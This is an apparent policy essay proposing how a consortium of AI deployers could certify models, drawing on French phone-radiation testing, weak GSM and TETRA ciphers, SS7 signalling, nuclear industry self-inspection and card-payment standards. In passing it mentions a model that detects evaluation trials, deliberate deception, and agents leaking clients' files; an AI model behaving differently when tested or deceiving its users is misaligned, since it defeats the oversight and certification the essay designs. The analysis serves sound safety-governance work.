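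ANFR also checks every software fix and ties the result to a version. The Crosscall Core S5 measured 4.33 W/kg on the limb test with one version and 1.45 W/kg with the next, and ANFR published both version numbers. The standard allows up to 30% uncertainty in these measurements, so the first version might have been within the limit of 4 W/kg, but ANFR treated it as a failure. An AI consortium would need a similar rule for narrow failures, agreed before anyone knows whose model will benefit.

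### The iPhone 12

Apple began selling the iPhone 12 in Europe in October 2020. In July 2022 ANFR's laboratory measured the phone at 5.615 W/kg on the limb test, above the limit of 4. The European Commission's decision on the case, reproduced in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsbeslutning (EU) 2025/1760* (2025), records the dispute that followed.

The phone has a function called Body Detect, which limits its power when movement suggests that someone is holding or carrying it. Apple argued that the laboratory had clamped the phone so tightly that it behaved as if it were lying on a table. It proposed a new test in which an Apple-designed motor would shake the phone 1 mm from the dummy. ANFR refused, partly because the test did not resemble normal use.

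In June 2023 Apple proposed pressing the volume button every 20 seconds instead, with the phone touching the dummy, and ANFR agreed. An accredited laboratory ran this test in August and measured 5.74 W/kg, 43% over the limit. On 12 September ANFR ordered the phone off the French market and threatened a recall if Apple did not correct the phones already in use, according to ANFR's *Temporary withdrawal from the market of the iPhone 12* (2023).

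Apple released an update on 25 October that kept the phone permanently at its lower power. New measurements showed that the update worked. ANFR lifted the ban in mainland France the next day and in the rest of French territory on 15 December (ANFR, *iPhone 12 marketing can resume in France*, 2023). But the fix took effect only on French networks, because Apple maintained that the phone had always complied.

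Ireland's regulator sided with Apple without testing the phone, relying on Apple's documents and on tests Apple had run with a notified body. In August 2025 the Commission ruled for France, noting that the laboratory had reported no trouble with the volume button and that the phone exceeded the limit on 4G alone. It also said that an independent evaluation should not depend on a manufacturer's tool, especially one whose algorithm is secret. Apple still disagrees and says in *Understanding iPhone 12 and SAR testing* that the phone was always safe, but it has extended the update to the whole European Union.

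Apple released a fix 43 days after the order, but the argument over how to test the phone had already taken about a year. A leading AI model could be obsolete before such an argument ended. A consortium should therefore agree on the test method before it certifies a model, and should not rely on a special test version or tool that outsiders cannot examine. It should also require any fix to reach every customer, because a developer could otherwise fix only the service that the consortium's testers use.

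### A provisional certificate for AI

A provisional certificate could last 120 days, since a basic outside assessment takes between a few weeks and a few months. To get one, the developer would have to pass a short set of automated tests and apply for the full assessment on the same day. It would also have to promise four things:

- to report every change to the model, its filters or its standing instructions
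- to keep the last fully certified version available until the new one passes
- to fix the new version for all customers if it fails, or withdraw it
- to pay members' reasonable costs of switching back

For AI developers, the equivalent of promising to retrofit phones is promising to fix or withdraw a faulty version. A developer can replace a model on its own servers within hours, which is far easier than finding thousands of handsets. But replacing the model does not undo harm that has already happened, such as an agent sending a client's files to a stranger.

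Members should therefore limit what they do with a provisionally certified model. They can set the number of tasks by dividing the loss they would accept by the expected loss per task, which is the failure rate times the loss per failure. If a model completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 0.1%. A bank willing to lose $100,000 during the provisional period could then let the agent handle two million refunds of $50, but only 2,000 tasks in which a breach would cost $50,000. Members should also switch off any tool that the short test did not cover. Untested phone functions did little harm if the owner never used them, but an agent may use a tool without being asked.

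A developer that releases a new version every 120 days could avoid the end date by going from one provisional certificate to the next, never finishing a full assessment. CEPT prevented this by setting one final date for all interim approvals. An AI consortium could refuse a second provisional certificate until the developer's previous model had passed a full assessment, with an exception for versions that only fix a fault.

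#### Sampling the live service

ANFR's inspectors buy or take the same phones that customers get. Members could similarly test an AI model by sending trials through their ordinary accounts, mixed with real work and drawn from several countries. Suppose a model failed 1% of a set of difficult trials when it was certified. Testers could run 1,000 similar trials each week and investigate if they saw 20 or more failures. If the model hadn't changed, they would get a false alarm only about once in 300 weeks. If the failure rate doubled, they would get an alarm in about half of all weeks and have a 95% chance of at least one within four weeks.

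This would catch a careless update or a cheaper model sold under the same name, but not a fault that appears once in a million uses or a model that detects the trials. Members' incident reports would therefore also have to trigger retesting, particularly if two members reported the same kind of fault.

#### Withdrawing a certificate

The iPhone 12 case shows where time limits are most needed:

| Step | iPhone 12 | Proposed limit for an AI model |
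|---|---|---|
| From the first failure to a new test proposal that both sides accepted | 11 months | None needed, because the method is already fixed |
| From there to a confirmed failure | 2 months | 10 days |
| From the withdrawal order to a fix | 43 days | 30 days |
| From the withdrawal order to a final ruling | 23 months | 30 days |

In an ordinary case, a second tester would repeat the failed trials within ten days, and the consortium would suspend the certificate if that tester confirmed the failure. If a fault was already hurting people, the consortium would suspend the certificate first and then repeat the trials, as CEPT's rule on significant errors allowed. The developer could lose many sales from a mistaken suspension, so the consortium should publish its evidence and let an independent reviewer overturn the decision quickly. Each member would still decide whether to stop using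 the model.

A developer that loses approval also needs a way to regain it. After ANFR ordered the recall of the Ulefone Note 16 Pro in early 2025, the company responsible released an update that reduced the phone's power, and ANFR confirmed that the phone then met the limit. An AI developer could likewise submit a repaired version, which would have to pass the test the original failed and a sample of the others, since a repair can cause new faults.

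The consortium should publish every confirmed failure by a fixed date, whether or not the developer has repaired it. In a parliamentary question, a member of France's Assemblée nationale relayed a campaign group's complaint that ANFR had released many reports of failed tests only after repeated requests, and that the iPhone 12 report took more than three and a half years. Publishing details of an unrepaired fault could help attackers, but the consortium could still name the model and the kind of failure.

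### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run a model without the developer's help. This makes part of the scheme easier because testers can examine the model as closely as they like, deployers can confirm that they have the certified file, and the developer cannot remotely change that file or remove an older version.

However, the promise to repair a faulty model largely fails. The French phones downloaded their updates automatically once they connected to a network, but a downloaded model may have no link to its developer. The developer can publish a better file and ask people to use it, but it can't make them do so and may not know who they are.

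Reporting changes and sampling the live service don't work well either. Anyone can retrain the model, and dozens of hosting companies may run it with different filters and settings, so a sample from one is weak evidence about the others. The consortium could certify each host's service separately and ask the host to make the promises that a developer would normally make. A deployer that runs the model on its own computers would have to do its own sampling and keep an older version ready.

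Withdrawing a certificate does almost nothing to prevent misuse once a model's weights are public. Members can stop using a model that turns out to give real help with a biological weapon, but the copies remain, and further training can remove their safeguards. The consortium should therefore not offer provisional certificates for misuse risks when the weights will be public. The full tests would have to come before publication, and a developer that gives its model away has little to lose if the consortium's members refuse to wait for it.

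## Harms the buyers do not bear: encryption and signalling in mobile networks

When someone misuses an AI model that anyone can download, most of the victims never bought it. Mobile operators had a milder version of this problem with eavesdropping. If a stranger listened to a call, the caller lost some privacy, but the call still went through and the operator still got paid. GSM phones passed thorough tests of whether they worked with the network, but weaknesses in call privacy lasted for years.

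### What a key protects

GSM encrypts a call between the phone and the base station. The phone scrambles the speech with a cipher, which is a mathematical procedure, and a secret key that the network also holds. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so an attacker who knows the cipher can always try them all:

Time to try every key = 2^(effective key length) / keys tried per second

The effective length can be shorter than the official one if the designers fixed some of the bits or left a shortcut in the cipher. These are the times for an attacker who tries a billion keys per second:

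| Effective length | Where it occurs | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | TEA1, a cipher for professional radios | 4 seconds |
| 40 bits | GEA-1, a cipher for early mobile data | 18 minutes |
| 54 bits | GSM calls in the 1990s | 208 days |
| 64 bits | GSM's official key length | 585 years |
| 128 bits | An early proposal for GSM | About 10²² years |

### Ciphers that governments wanted weak

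GSM's designers first proposed a 128-bit encryption key, which they expected to stay secure for 15 years, according to Computing's *GSM mobile security was weakened after pressure from the UK*. Jan Arild Audestad, a Norwegian engineer on the project, recalled that British negotiators wanted 48 bits. West Germany objected because it feared spying from East Germany. They compromised on a 64-bit key with the last ten bits always set to zero, which left 54 effective bits. Thomas Haug, who chaired the GSM group, said a British delegate told him that the secret services wanted to eavesdrop more easily (The Local's *Britain lobbied to weaken security on GSM phones* (2014)).

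These recollections date from about 25 years later, and Haug's is second-hand. But *A5* (Anderson, 1994) had already described a "terrific row" among NATO signals agencies in which Germany wanted strong encryption. *Researchers Crack Code In Cell Phones* (Markoff, 1998) reported that researchers found the ten zeros in 1998. Governments were probably not the only reason for the short key, since Computing notes that phones with 128-bit encryption could not have been sold in communist Eastern Europe.

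The operators' group approved GSM's first cipher, A5/1, in 1988–89 and kept the design secret. There seems to be no published review from the time. Anderson called it a French design. In 1994 he received an incomplete description in two anonymous envelopes and posted it online. Britain's signals agency, GCHQ, had just stopped another academic from giving a talk on A5/1's weaknesses. Marc Briceno worked out the full design from a phone in 1999.

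In December 2009 researchers released tables for looking up A5/1 keys. According to *GSM encryption crack made public* (Willis, 2010), they had computed the tables on 40 ordinary PCs in a few months. The GSM Association (GSMA) said people were overstating the impact and that earlier academic work had not led to a practical attack on live networks (*Mobile Phone Encryption Crack Downplayed by GSMA*, eWEEK). Its security group had been much more worried in 2007, when it warned that the industry had no widely deployed backup if A5/1 failed.

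### A careful review of a weak cipher

Export restrictions on A5/1 became a problem as GSM spread beyond Europe, so the operators asked ETSI's Security Algorithms Group of Experts (SAGE) for a second cipher, A5/2. ETSI's *Report on the specification and evaluation of the GSM cipher algorithm A5/2* (1996) describes the work, which took from November 1992 to March 1993.

The documented procedure looks thorough. Two organisations designed the cipher and five others evaluated it, with more time budgeted for the evaluation (9.25 person-months) than for the design (6.5). The cipher failed one of the evaluators' 18 statistical tests, then passed after the designers changed it. In their mathematical analysis, the evaluators found nothing that would allow practical eavesdropping. Every SAGE member approved the result, and six national authorities confirmed that it suited the operators' export policy.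 SAGE kept its evaluation report secret, and the operators' group did the same with the cipher.

Briceno also extracted A5/2 from a phone in 1999, and three other researchers broke it immediately. *Instant Ciphertext-Only Cryptanalysis of GSM Encrypted Communication* (Barkan, Biham and Keller, 2003) described an attack that could find a key in less than a second on a personal computer, using a few dozen milliseconds of an encrypted call.

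SAGE's instructions required a cipher that governments would let companies export, and asked only that a GSM call be no easier to tap than a fixed telephone line. SAGE never published its evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell whether its members missed the weakness or accepted it because of the export requirement. Either way, separating the designers from the evaluators did not help customers much, since both teams worked to the same weak requirements.

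Conformance testing could not have caught this problem. SAGE supplied test data so that manufacturers could check that their phones ran A5/2 as specified. The operators' policy was that future phones "shall support" A5/1, A5/2 and unencrypted calls, so a manufacturer that left out A5/2 to protect its customers would have violated it.

A5/2 also endangered customers whose operators used A5/1. A phone used the same key for both ciphers, so an attacker posing as a network could make the phone switch to A5/2, recover the key and then decrypt calls encrypted with A5/1.

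### Four years to remove A5/2

The GSMA's security group took the 2003 attack seriously. GSM Association's *A5/2 withdrawal from handsets* (2004) warned of fraud, false bills and eavesdropping, and proposed removing A5/2 from phones and networks by the end of 2005. At the time, most GSM operators used A5/2 for export reasons. The group had already secured permission to export A5/1 to them, and it assumed that switching would require only a minor software upgrade.

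The switch away from A5/2 still ran late, and Osmocom's *Withdrawal of A5/2 algorithim support* traces the delay through the minutes of 3GPP meetings. Osmocom's developers write open-source mobile software and are scornful of the industry, but the minutes they quote support much of their criticism. In July 2006 some manufacturers were still reluctant to remove A5/2 because some operators, mainly in North America, were using it. The security group replied that A5/2 protected calls no better than no encryption, so operators that had not upgraded could run without encryption.

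This also raised the concern that some phones would warn customers that their calls were not encrypted, which might alarm them. The group pointed out that operators could turn off the warning with a setting on the SIM card. Operators could therefore avoid complaints without encrypting the calls.

The Global Certification Forum (GCF) began work on tests to check that manufacturers had removed A5/2. The GSMA issued a closure report in July 2007, almost four years after the 2003 attack and about eight years after the first attack.

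### SIM cards that criminals could copy

GSM also had to stop people from making calls at someone else's expense. The network sends the SIM card a random number, the card combines it with a secret stored inside, and the network checks the answer. Each operator could choose the algorithm for this calculation. Many used COMP128, an example algorithm that the operators' group provided. The group never officially published COMP128's design, and no independent review seems to have appeared before 1998.

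In April 1998 Briceno and the Berkeley researchers Ian Goldberg and David Wagner announced that they had recovered the secret from a SIM card after nearly ten hours of electronic probing. A criminal who did this could copy the card and make calls on the victim's account. George Schmitt, president of the American operator Omnipoint, congratulated them but said "we're not at any risk of fraud". His reason, according to RFE/RL's *Europe* (1998), was that nobody could extract the secret over the air. Barkan and colleagues later wrote that a false base station could collect the necessary data over the air within a few hours.

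Copied cards could have lost operators money, but in November 2009, more than eleven years later, the GSMA was still working on withdrawing the original version of COMP128. The next two versions were also secret. Replacing the original meant replacing SIM cards, and Brumley (2004) says in *A3/A8 & COMP128* that providers ignored the threat although the weakness was known. Both the researchers and the operators had called the risk of copying remote compared with the risk on analogue phones, so operators probably expected to lose less from fraud than they would spend on new cards. A company that bears the loss from a fault has a reason to fix it only when the loss is larger than the cost of the fix.

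### Phones that could not recognise a false network

A GSM network checks the SIM card, but the phone does not check the network. Anyone with suitable radio equipment could therefore pose as a base station and tell nearby phones not to encrypt their calls. *On the Security of 3GPP Networks* confirms that GSM's designers had not addressed attackers impersonating network equipment.

Brookson writes in *GSM SECURITY* that GSM's designers aimed for a system as secure as the public telephone network. Mobile calls were expensive then, and Køien (2022) recalls in *Access Security in Mobile Systems* that billing fraud was a real problem. The design protected operators from dishonest callers better than it protected callers from anyone posing as an operator.

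3GPP corrected this in third-generation (3G) networks by letting the phone check that the network was genuine. The first 3G network opened in 2001, ten years after the first GSM network. But phones continued to support GSM (2G) so that they would work where there was no newer network. *Vulnerability by Design in Mobile Network Security* (Jøsang, Miralabé and Dallot, 2015) calls 2G the "weakest link" because it limits the security of mobile networks in general. In 2021, Google added a setting to Android 12 that lets users switch off 2G.

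### A 64-bit key with 40 bits of protection

SAGE designed another secret cipher, GEA-1, in 1998 for GPRS, GSM's mobile data service. ETSI's *Report on the specification, evaluation and usage of the GSM GPRS Encryption* (1998) gives a budget of 429 person-days, about 205 of them for design and 150 for evaluation. The cipher had to last at least ten years and be "generally exportable", and SAGE was to make it as strong as it could within those requirements. SAGE's members again declared themselves satisfied, and six national authorities again approved. The evaluation stayed secret too.

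In 2011 the researchers Karsten Nohl and Luca Melette worked out GEA-1's design and broke it on stage in less than 15 minutes, but they did not publish the details. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues (2021) published the first full analysis, *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2*, after an anonymous source gave them the design. Part of the cipher's starting state could take only 2⁴⁰ values instead of the roughly 2⁶⁴ it should have had, which cut the attacker's work by a factor of nearly 17 million.

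Beierle and colleagues built a million random variants of the relevant components to see how often such a weakness would arise by accident, and none was nearly as weak. They concluded that the designers had probably put the weakness there on purpose to satisfy export rules. A French decree of 1998 relaxed controls on the import and use of products whose keys took no more than 2⁴⁰ trials to find. But it also exempted ordinary mobile phones, so the matching number is suggestive but doesn't prove which country's rules mattered. If the weakness was deliberate, at least some of the designers must have known about it, but nobody has shown whether the evaluators did.

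ETSI banned GEA-1 from new phones in 2013. Beierle and colleagues tested six phones released between 2016 and 2018, including models from Apple, Samsung and Huawei, and found that all six supported GEA-1. Networks had largely stopped using it, but if a phone still supported it, an attacker with a false base station could exploit that to decrypt the phone's earlier traffic.

The researchers reported this to the GSMA, which contacted the manufacturers and the Global Certification Forum (GCF). Manufacturers had broken a written rule for about seven years, and nobody in the certification scheme had noticed. Once outsiders had found the problem, GCF added two tests for the absence of GEA-1, so it could check every newly certified phone. The tests became available for certification in January 2021. ETSI also decided to remove GEA-2, a stronger but still inadequate successor (Ruhr University Bochum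 (2021)).

### Networks that trusted every request

Signalling System No. 7 (SS7) carries the messages that networks exchange to connect calls, deliver texts and locate travelling customers. International standards bodies developed it when a few telephone companies, mostly state monopolies, ran the networks and trusted each other. Networks usually answered each other's requests without checking whether the sender had a good reason for asking.

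Experts knew about this weakness early. *On the Security of 3GPP Networks*, from 2000, lists interception and impersonation of signalling among three real security concerns for GSM. In February 2008 a GSMA group was about to discuss two ways of protecting SS7, "if they choose to do something", according to minutes that Osmocom quotes. Later that year Tobias Engel, a German researcher, showed publicly that outsiders could use SS7 to locate phones.

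In separate demonstrations at a Hamburg conference in December 2014, Engel and Nohl showed that someone with SS7 access could track a phone and intercept its calls and texts. The GSMA issued guidance on filtering signalling messages. Operators were to block messages that should never come from another network, accept others only from the customer's home operator, and check a third group for plausibility, for example by checking whether the customer could have travelled to a distant country in the past hour.

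In January 2017 criminals also used SS7 to redirect text messages containing bank security codes, and emptied the accounts of some O2 customers in Germany. The text messages cost O2 almost nothing, and the losses from the theft fell on the customers and their banks.

Many operators were slow to act on the guidance. According to a 2020 report from the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecoms, fewer than 30% of operators in the European Union and fewer than 0.5% in developing countries had implemented the recommended protections. The second figure would amount to only a few companies, so it is probably a rough estimate. In 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission was still asking operators what protections they had installed and what attacks they had seen.

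Some operators also leased out Global Titles, the network addresses that senders use for signalling messages. The operator earned income from the lease, but a dishonest lessee could use the address to spy on the customers of any other network. The GSMA published a code of conduct on Global Title leasing in 2023. Britain's telecoms regulator, Ofcom, decided that the industry's own efforts had not worked. In April 2025, more than ten years after the Hamburg demonstrations, it banned new leases and set deadlines for ending existing ones.

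### Police radios

TETRA, an ETSI standard from 1995, is a radio system for police, ambulance crews, soldiers and companies that run power grids or railways. Its buyers have far more to lose from eavesdropping than a mobile operator does, but they still bought equipment with a weak cipher.

In July 2023 Midnight Blue, a Dutch security company, disclosed five weaknesses in TETRA. The most striking was in TEA1, a cipher for commercial users and export. Its official key had 80 bits, but a hidden step reduced it to 32, and the researchers could break it on an ordinary laptop in about a minute. They had told the Dutch authorities in December 2021 and waited to publish while manufacturers prepared fixes.

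ETSI rejected the description of TEA1 as a back door. It said it had worked on TETRA's security with national security agencies and that export rules determined the strength of the encryption. ETSI introduced newer ciphers in 2022. In November 2023 it agreed to publish TETRA's ciphers, including the original ones it had kept secret for 28 years.

A buyer of TEA1 radios might have known that the radios used an export cipher, but not that its key was effectively 32 bits long. So even buyers with a strong interest in safety may choose badly if nobody tells them about a weakness and they can't look for it themselves.

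### Why the weaknesses lasted

Government pressure best explains why A5/2 and GEA-1 were weak to begin with. It explains less about why A5/2 stayed in use for so long, because by May 2004 the GSMA had permission to export A5/1 as a replacement. Operators and manufacturers were responsible for most of the delay over the next three years.

Secrecy mainly delayed the discovery of weaknesses. Outsiders broke A5/2 as soon as they could read it, so an open review in 1993 would probably have exposed the cipher's weakness before most of its users bought equipment. But publication did not lead to quick repairs. A partial description of A5/1 had been online since 1994, and operators were still using the cipher in 2009.

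The slow adoption of A5/3, a stronger replacement for A5/1, is better evidence about incentives. ETSI and 3GPP had it ready in 2002, and phones and networks were meant to support it by October 2004. In May 2007 the GSMA's security group found "virtually no support" for it. Replacing A5/2 reduced the operators' risk of fraud, whereas A5/3 mostly protected customers from eavesdropping. The upgrades probably also differed in cost. In 2009 GSMA members were still discussing how to make it possible to change ciphers in future through software alone, which suggests that some networks needed new equipment for A5/3.

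Old equipment also made weaknesses harder to remove. The earliest GSM phones supported only A5/1 and unencrypted calls, so networks that used A5/2 had to accept unencrypted calls from those phones. Each new phone supported old ciphers so that it would work on old networks, which let attackers choose the weakest cipher it supported.

AI developers can create the same problem by keeping older models or special modes available to customers who depend on them. A consortium should therefore test the weakest option that a developer still offers under the certified product's name. It should take particular care if it asks a developer to keep an older version running as a backup, because the old version may lack the filters that protect the new one.

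### What the industry got right

GSM was considerably safer than the analogue systems it replaced. Criminals could copy an analogue phone's identity from its radio signals, and this fraud had become costly. SIM cards greatly reduced it. Operators also had more to gain from this protection than from any other, which fits Anderson's observation in *Crypto in Europe* that very few working encryption systems were concerned with secrecy. Anderson gave cash machines and satellite television as examples of systems that used encryption to prevent fraud.

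Customers gained privacy as well. *On the Security of 3GPP Networks* says that encrypting a public telephone system automatically was "radical" at the time, and that open evaluation was "just not an option". Without the compromise over key length, governments might have blocked encryption altogether or kept GSM out of some countries.

Later practice was much better. SAGE helped develop KASUMI, the first 3G cipher, and this time ETSI and 3GPP published the design. In 2002 3GPP members also agreed to publish every document on A5/3, which used KASUMI, including the design and evaluation report. Outside cryptographers found a weakness in KASUMI in 2010, but their attack needed conditions that 3G networks do not provide. By then 3GPP had added a second, unrelated cipher. SAGE probably had adequate expertise all along, and it produced better results once its requirements were stronger and outsiders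 could check its work.

Publication helped because independent researchers were willing to attack the ciphers uninvited. In the 1990s they could also take a phone apart and recover a secret design. Outsiders can't do this with an AI model that runs only on its developer's computers. They can send it questions, but the developer may close their accounts if it decides their tests break its rules. A consortium's members could use their purchasing contracts to require developers to protect good-faith researchers, and could pay for the researchers' access.

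### Which AI harms would deployers notice?

Eavesdropping on GSM was usually invisible, and its victims could rarely show which weakness had exposed them. Some AI harms have both features, but others show up quickly in a deployer's accounts:

| Harm | Who bears most of it | Would the deployer notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers and failed tasks | Deployer and its customers | Usually within days or weeks |
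| Leak of the deployer's own files | Deployer | Often, but perhaps late |
| Leak of customers' data | Customers, then the deployer through fines and lost business | Often only after a complaint |
| Unfair rejection of job or loan applicants | Applicants | Only if it compares results across groups |
| Agent damages another company's systems | The other company, unless it can trace the agent | Sometimes |
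| Strangers use the model for fraud or hacking | The public and other businesses | Rarely |
| Model gives real help with a biological weapon | The public | Almost never in advance |
| Developer loses control of an unreleased model | Potentially anyone | No, because it has not bought the model |

Which harms the buyers bear can change. Banks lose money to fraudsters who use AI, including models the banks never bought, so banks have some interest in tests for misuse. A health ministry would bear much of the cost of an epidemic. Courts can also make a deployer pay for harm to a stranger, but only if the victim can identify the deployer and show that its system caused the harm. This is easier for a rejected loan applicant than for someone who catches an engineered disease.

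The comparison with encryption is also imperfect because governments deliberately asked for weak ciphers, whereas most AI safety faults are accidents that nobody wants. Still, an intelligence agency that discovers a useful weakness in a widely used model might prefer that it stay unfixed. A consortium will need government experts for some weapons tests, and it should say publicly when a government asks it to drop or weaken one of these tests, even if it cannot say why.

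### What deployers would pay to test

A test is worth paying for if it saves members more than it costs. If members avoid the harm whenever the test finds a fault, then:

Value to members = chance of a fault × chance the test finds it × total harm × members' share of the harm

Suppose two tests cost $1 million each, and each has a 60% chance of finding the fault it looks for if that fault exists. The first looks for a fault that leaks clients' files. There is a 10% chance that this fault exists. It would cause $50 million of harm, and members would bear 80% of that. The test is worth $2.4 million to them, so they should pay for it.

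The second test checks whether a model will help with biological weapons. The chance of a fault is only 1%, but the harm would be $10 billion. Members would bear 0.1% of that, so the test is worth $60,000 to them and $60 million to society. It would do 20 times as much good as the first test, yet members acting only in their own interest would refuse to fund it. They would break even if their share of the harm rose to about 1.7%, for example through legal liability. These numbers are invented, and nobody can estimate the chance of such a fault with much confidence, but the members' decision would stay the same over a wide range of assumptions.

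A deployer consortium would therefore probably fund good tests of accuracy, permissions, data leaks and resistance to hidden instructions. It would also fund tests of unfair treatment where discrimination law is strong. It would spend too little on tests for weapons risks, misuse against strangers and deliberate deception that does not interfere with members' work. Tests during development would get the lowest priority, because buyers have the least leverage at that stage.

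However, the GSMA's security group pressed for the removal of A5/2 even though some of its own members were reluctant, which suggests that professional staff can push an industry body somewhat further than its members' narrow interests would. Staff did better when they could point to a published attack, and when GCF could turn their demand into a test.

A consortium could reserve part of its testing budget for such staff to assess harms that members do not bear. A quarter of a $12 million annual budget, or $3 million, would pay for three assessments a year at $1 million each. Outside experts could choose the tests, and the members' three-year funding commitment could cover this money too. Members might still decline to renew it when the commitment ended, especially if the tests had found nothing and no customer, insurer or regulator had asked about them.

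## Sanctions and state backing in nuclear power, card payments and chemicals

American nuclear operators listened to their industry's own inspectors largely because of an insurer and a government regulator. Shops and payment companies that handle card data risk fines under their contracts. American chemical manufacturers could neglect their trade association's safety programme for years without losing their membership. A deployer consortium would face the same enforcement problem if a member hid an incident or kept using a model that had failed.

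### Why nuclear operators inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", and that December the plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO has no legal authority over the operators, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor.

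In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill considered INPO as a model for oil drilling and described how its inspections worked. Teams of about 20 people inspected each of the 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of each team were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from operators for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other operators for that one inspection. They spent two weeks at the plant and another three or four weeks on preparation and review. They examined maintenance, training and attitudes to safety, watched the staff handle simulator exercises, and graded the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

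Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 operators in a private room and revealed every plant's grade. About 40% of plants had a 1, and 10–15% had a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain why there and then. At the dinner for all conference guests, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. Other companies might lend staff to a struggling plant.

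INPO could afford good inspectors. Its budget for 2010 was $99 million, or about $950,000 per reactor, and it matched the industry's salaries.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the industry's mutual insurer, also charged less for plants with good grades. It required operators to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight, and by 2011 no operator had ever left INPO. NEIL covers essentially all the property of American nuclear utilities, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024), so an operator that lost its cover would have had trouble replacing it.

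The best-known study of INPO, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), is named for the operators' position after Three Mile Island. Another serious accident at the worst plant could have turned the public against all of them, and every operator needed a federal licence. Operators could not move their reactors or use them for anything else. Federal law also makes every reactor owner help pay compensation if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's liability insurance covers. The companies had little to lose by helping each other, because regulation limited competition between them.

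### Three years of warnings at Peach Bottom

INPO's reputation for toughness rests largely on Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant that Philadelphia Electric ran and partly owned. The commission on the oil spill says INPO's concerns prompted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to close the plant. INPO's president, Zack Pate, gave a different account in a January 1988 letter, which Philadelphia Electric's president, Austin (1988), forwarded to the NRC.

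INPO's inspectors reported declining performance at Peach Bottom in December 1984. A year later they gave the plant a 5, the worst possible grade, and in October 1986 they raised it to a 4. The plant stayed open for more than a year after receiving the 5, until the NRC ordered it to shut on 31 March 1987 following reports that operators were sleeping on shift. According to Pate, those reports came from contract engineers whom the company had hired to make its operators more professional. The engineers had first told the company's management, without success. By 2011, according to the oil spill commission, a 5 would have triggered a shutdown.

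INPO also did not know how bad things had been. In December 1987, after Philadelphia Electric's management had resisted, an INPO manager read the company's interviews with staff. Witnesses described operators playing video games and having paper-ball fights in the control room. They said that everyone in the room had once been asleep.

In his letter, Pate told the company's board that this was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He complained that plant staff had lost their jobs while nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held responsible. He also asked the company to send copies of the letter to its insurer, the plant's other owners and the NRC. Austin resigned on 3 February 1988, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group. Later that year the NRC imposed its largest fine yet on a utility (NRC, 1988).

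Three years of private criticism had achieved little against managers who rejected it. The criticism had much more effect once the plant was shut, because Philadelphia Electric needed the NRC's consent to restart the reactors. An AI consortium could copy Pate's method by telling a member's board, insurer and regulator about any serious failure the member has not dealt with after 30 days. It should also let employees and contractors report problems directly, because the engineers on the night shifts had seen what INPO's inspectors missed.

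### What the regulator added

INPO could mostly rely on persuasion because the NRC had the power to fine a plant or close it. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), quote Rees's description of the NRC as the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They also report that INPO had twice shown the NRC an assessment it had made of a plant. Each time, the NRC inspected the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

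A regulator that trusts an industry's inspectors may do less itself. In 1981 the NRC made ten special inspections of how plants were managed. It later cut the number to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar work. In 1991 GAO found no evidence that the NRC was still substituting INPO's work for its own inspections. But about 12 times in two years, the NRC had decided not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the operators. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices even in these cases, because they were public and INPO's warnings were not.

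INPO told GAO that publicity would make staff less frank with inspectors and encourage operators to aim for the legal minimum. This argument is reasonable when a regulator has its own inspectors at every plant and can read INPO's reports. An AI consortium that kept its results secret would have no such regulator checking them.

INPO may soon have less support from the NRC. In March 2026 the NRC's commissioners adopted a leaner oversight system that, together with other changes, cuts routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The NRC attributes the cut partly to the industry's better performance. The commissioners also told NRC staff to review the agency's agreement with INPO after an assessment due in December 2028. If plants remain as safe with less federal inspection, INPO may have depended on the NRC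 less than Rees thought, though serious accidents are so rare that it could take decades to tell.

American plants have become safer since INPO's founding. They have far fewer emergency shutdowns, for example. But the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to INPO. INPO and the NRC both missed a large corrosion hole in the top of the reactor at Davis-Besse in Ohio, which workers found in 2002.

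### Card payments: a pass before the breach

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) sets rules for how companies protect card details. Visa, Mastercard and other card networks enforce it through a chain of contracts. A network can fine the bank that handles a shop's card payments, and the bank can pass the fine on to the shop. Small shops usually assess themselves. Large shops hire assessors approved by the networks' standards council, so they choose and pay their own inspectors, as Gujarat's factories did under the old system.

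Heartland Payment Systems, then America's sixth-largest payment processor, passed its assessment in April 2008, according to Electronic Payments International. In January 2009 it disclosed that malicious software had got into its systems. Visa removed Heartland and another processor, RBS WorldPay, from the list of compliant companies in March, according to CU Times' *Visa pulls Heartland from security standard compliant list* (2009).

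By March 2009, three processors had suffered breaches and all claimed to have been compliant, according to a post by the pseudonymous editor of a website on data breaches (Dissent, 2009, *Three processors breached, all claim to have been compliant*). Visa maintained that investigators had never found a company to be compliant at the time it was breached. *Heartland Reestablishes PCI Compliance* (2009), by the law firm Fox Rothschild, gives an account similar to Visa's, in which Heartland passed its assessment and later fell out of compliance.

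Both could be right, because an assessment describes a company only on the days the assessor looks. But Visa's argument would protect almost any standard from criticism. Suppose a standard has 250 controls, each working on 99.5% of days. If lapses are independent, the chance that all 250 are working on a given day is 0.995²⁵⁰, or about 29%. An investigator would therefore find at least one lapse after about 71% of breaches, even if no lapse had helped the thieves. To show that the standard would have prevented the breach, the investigator has to identify the lapse that let the thieves in.

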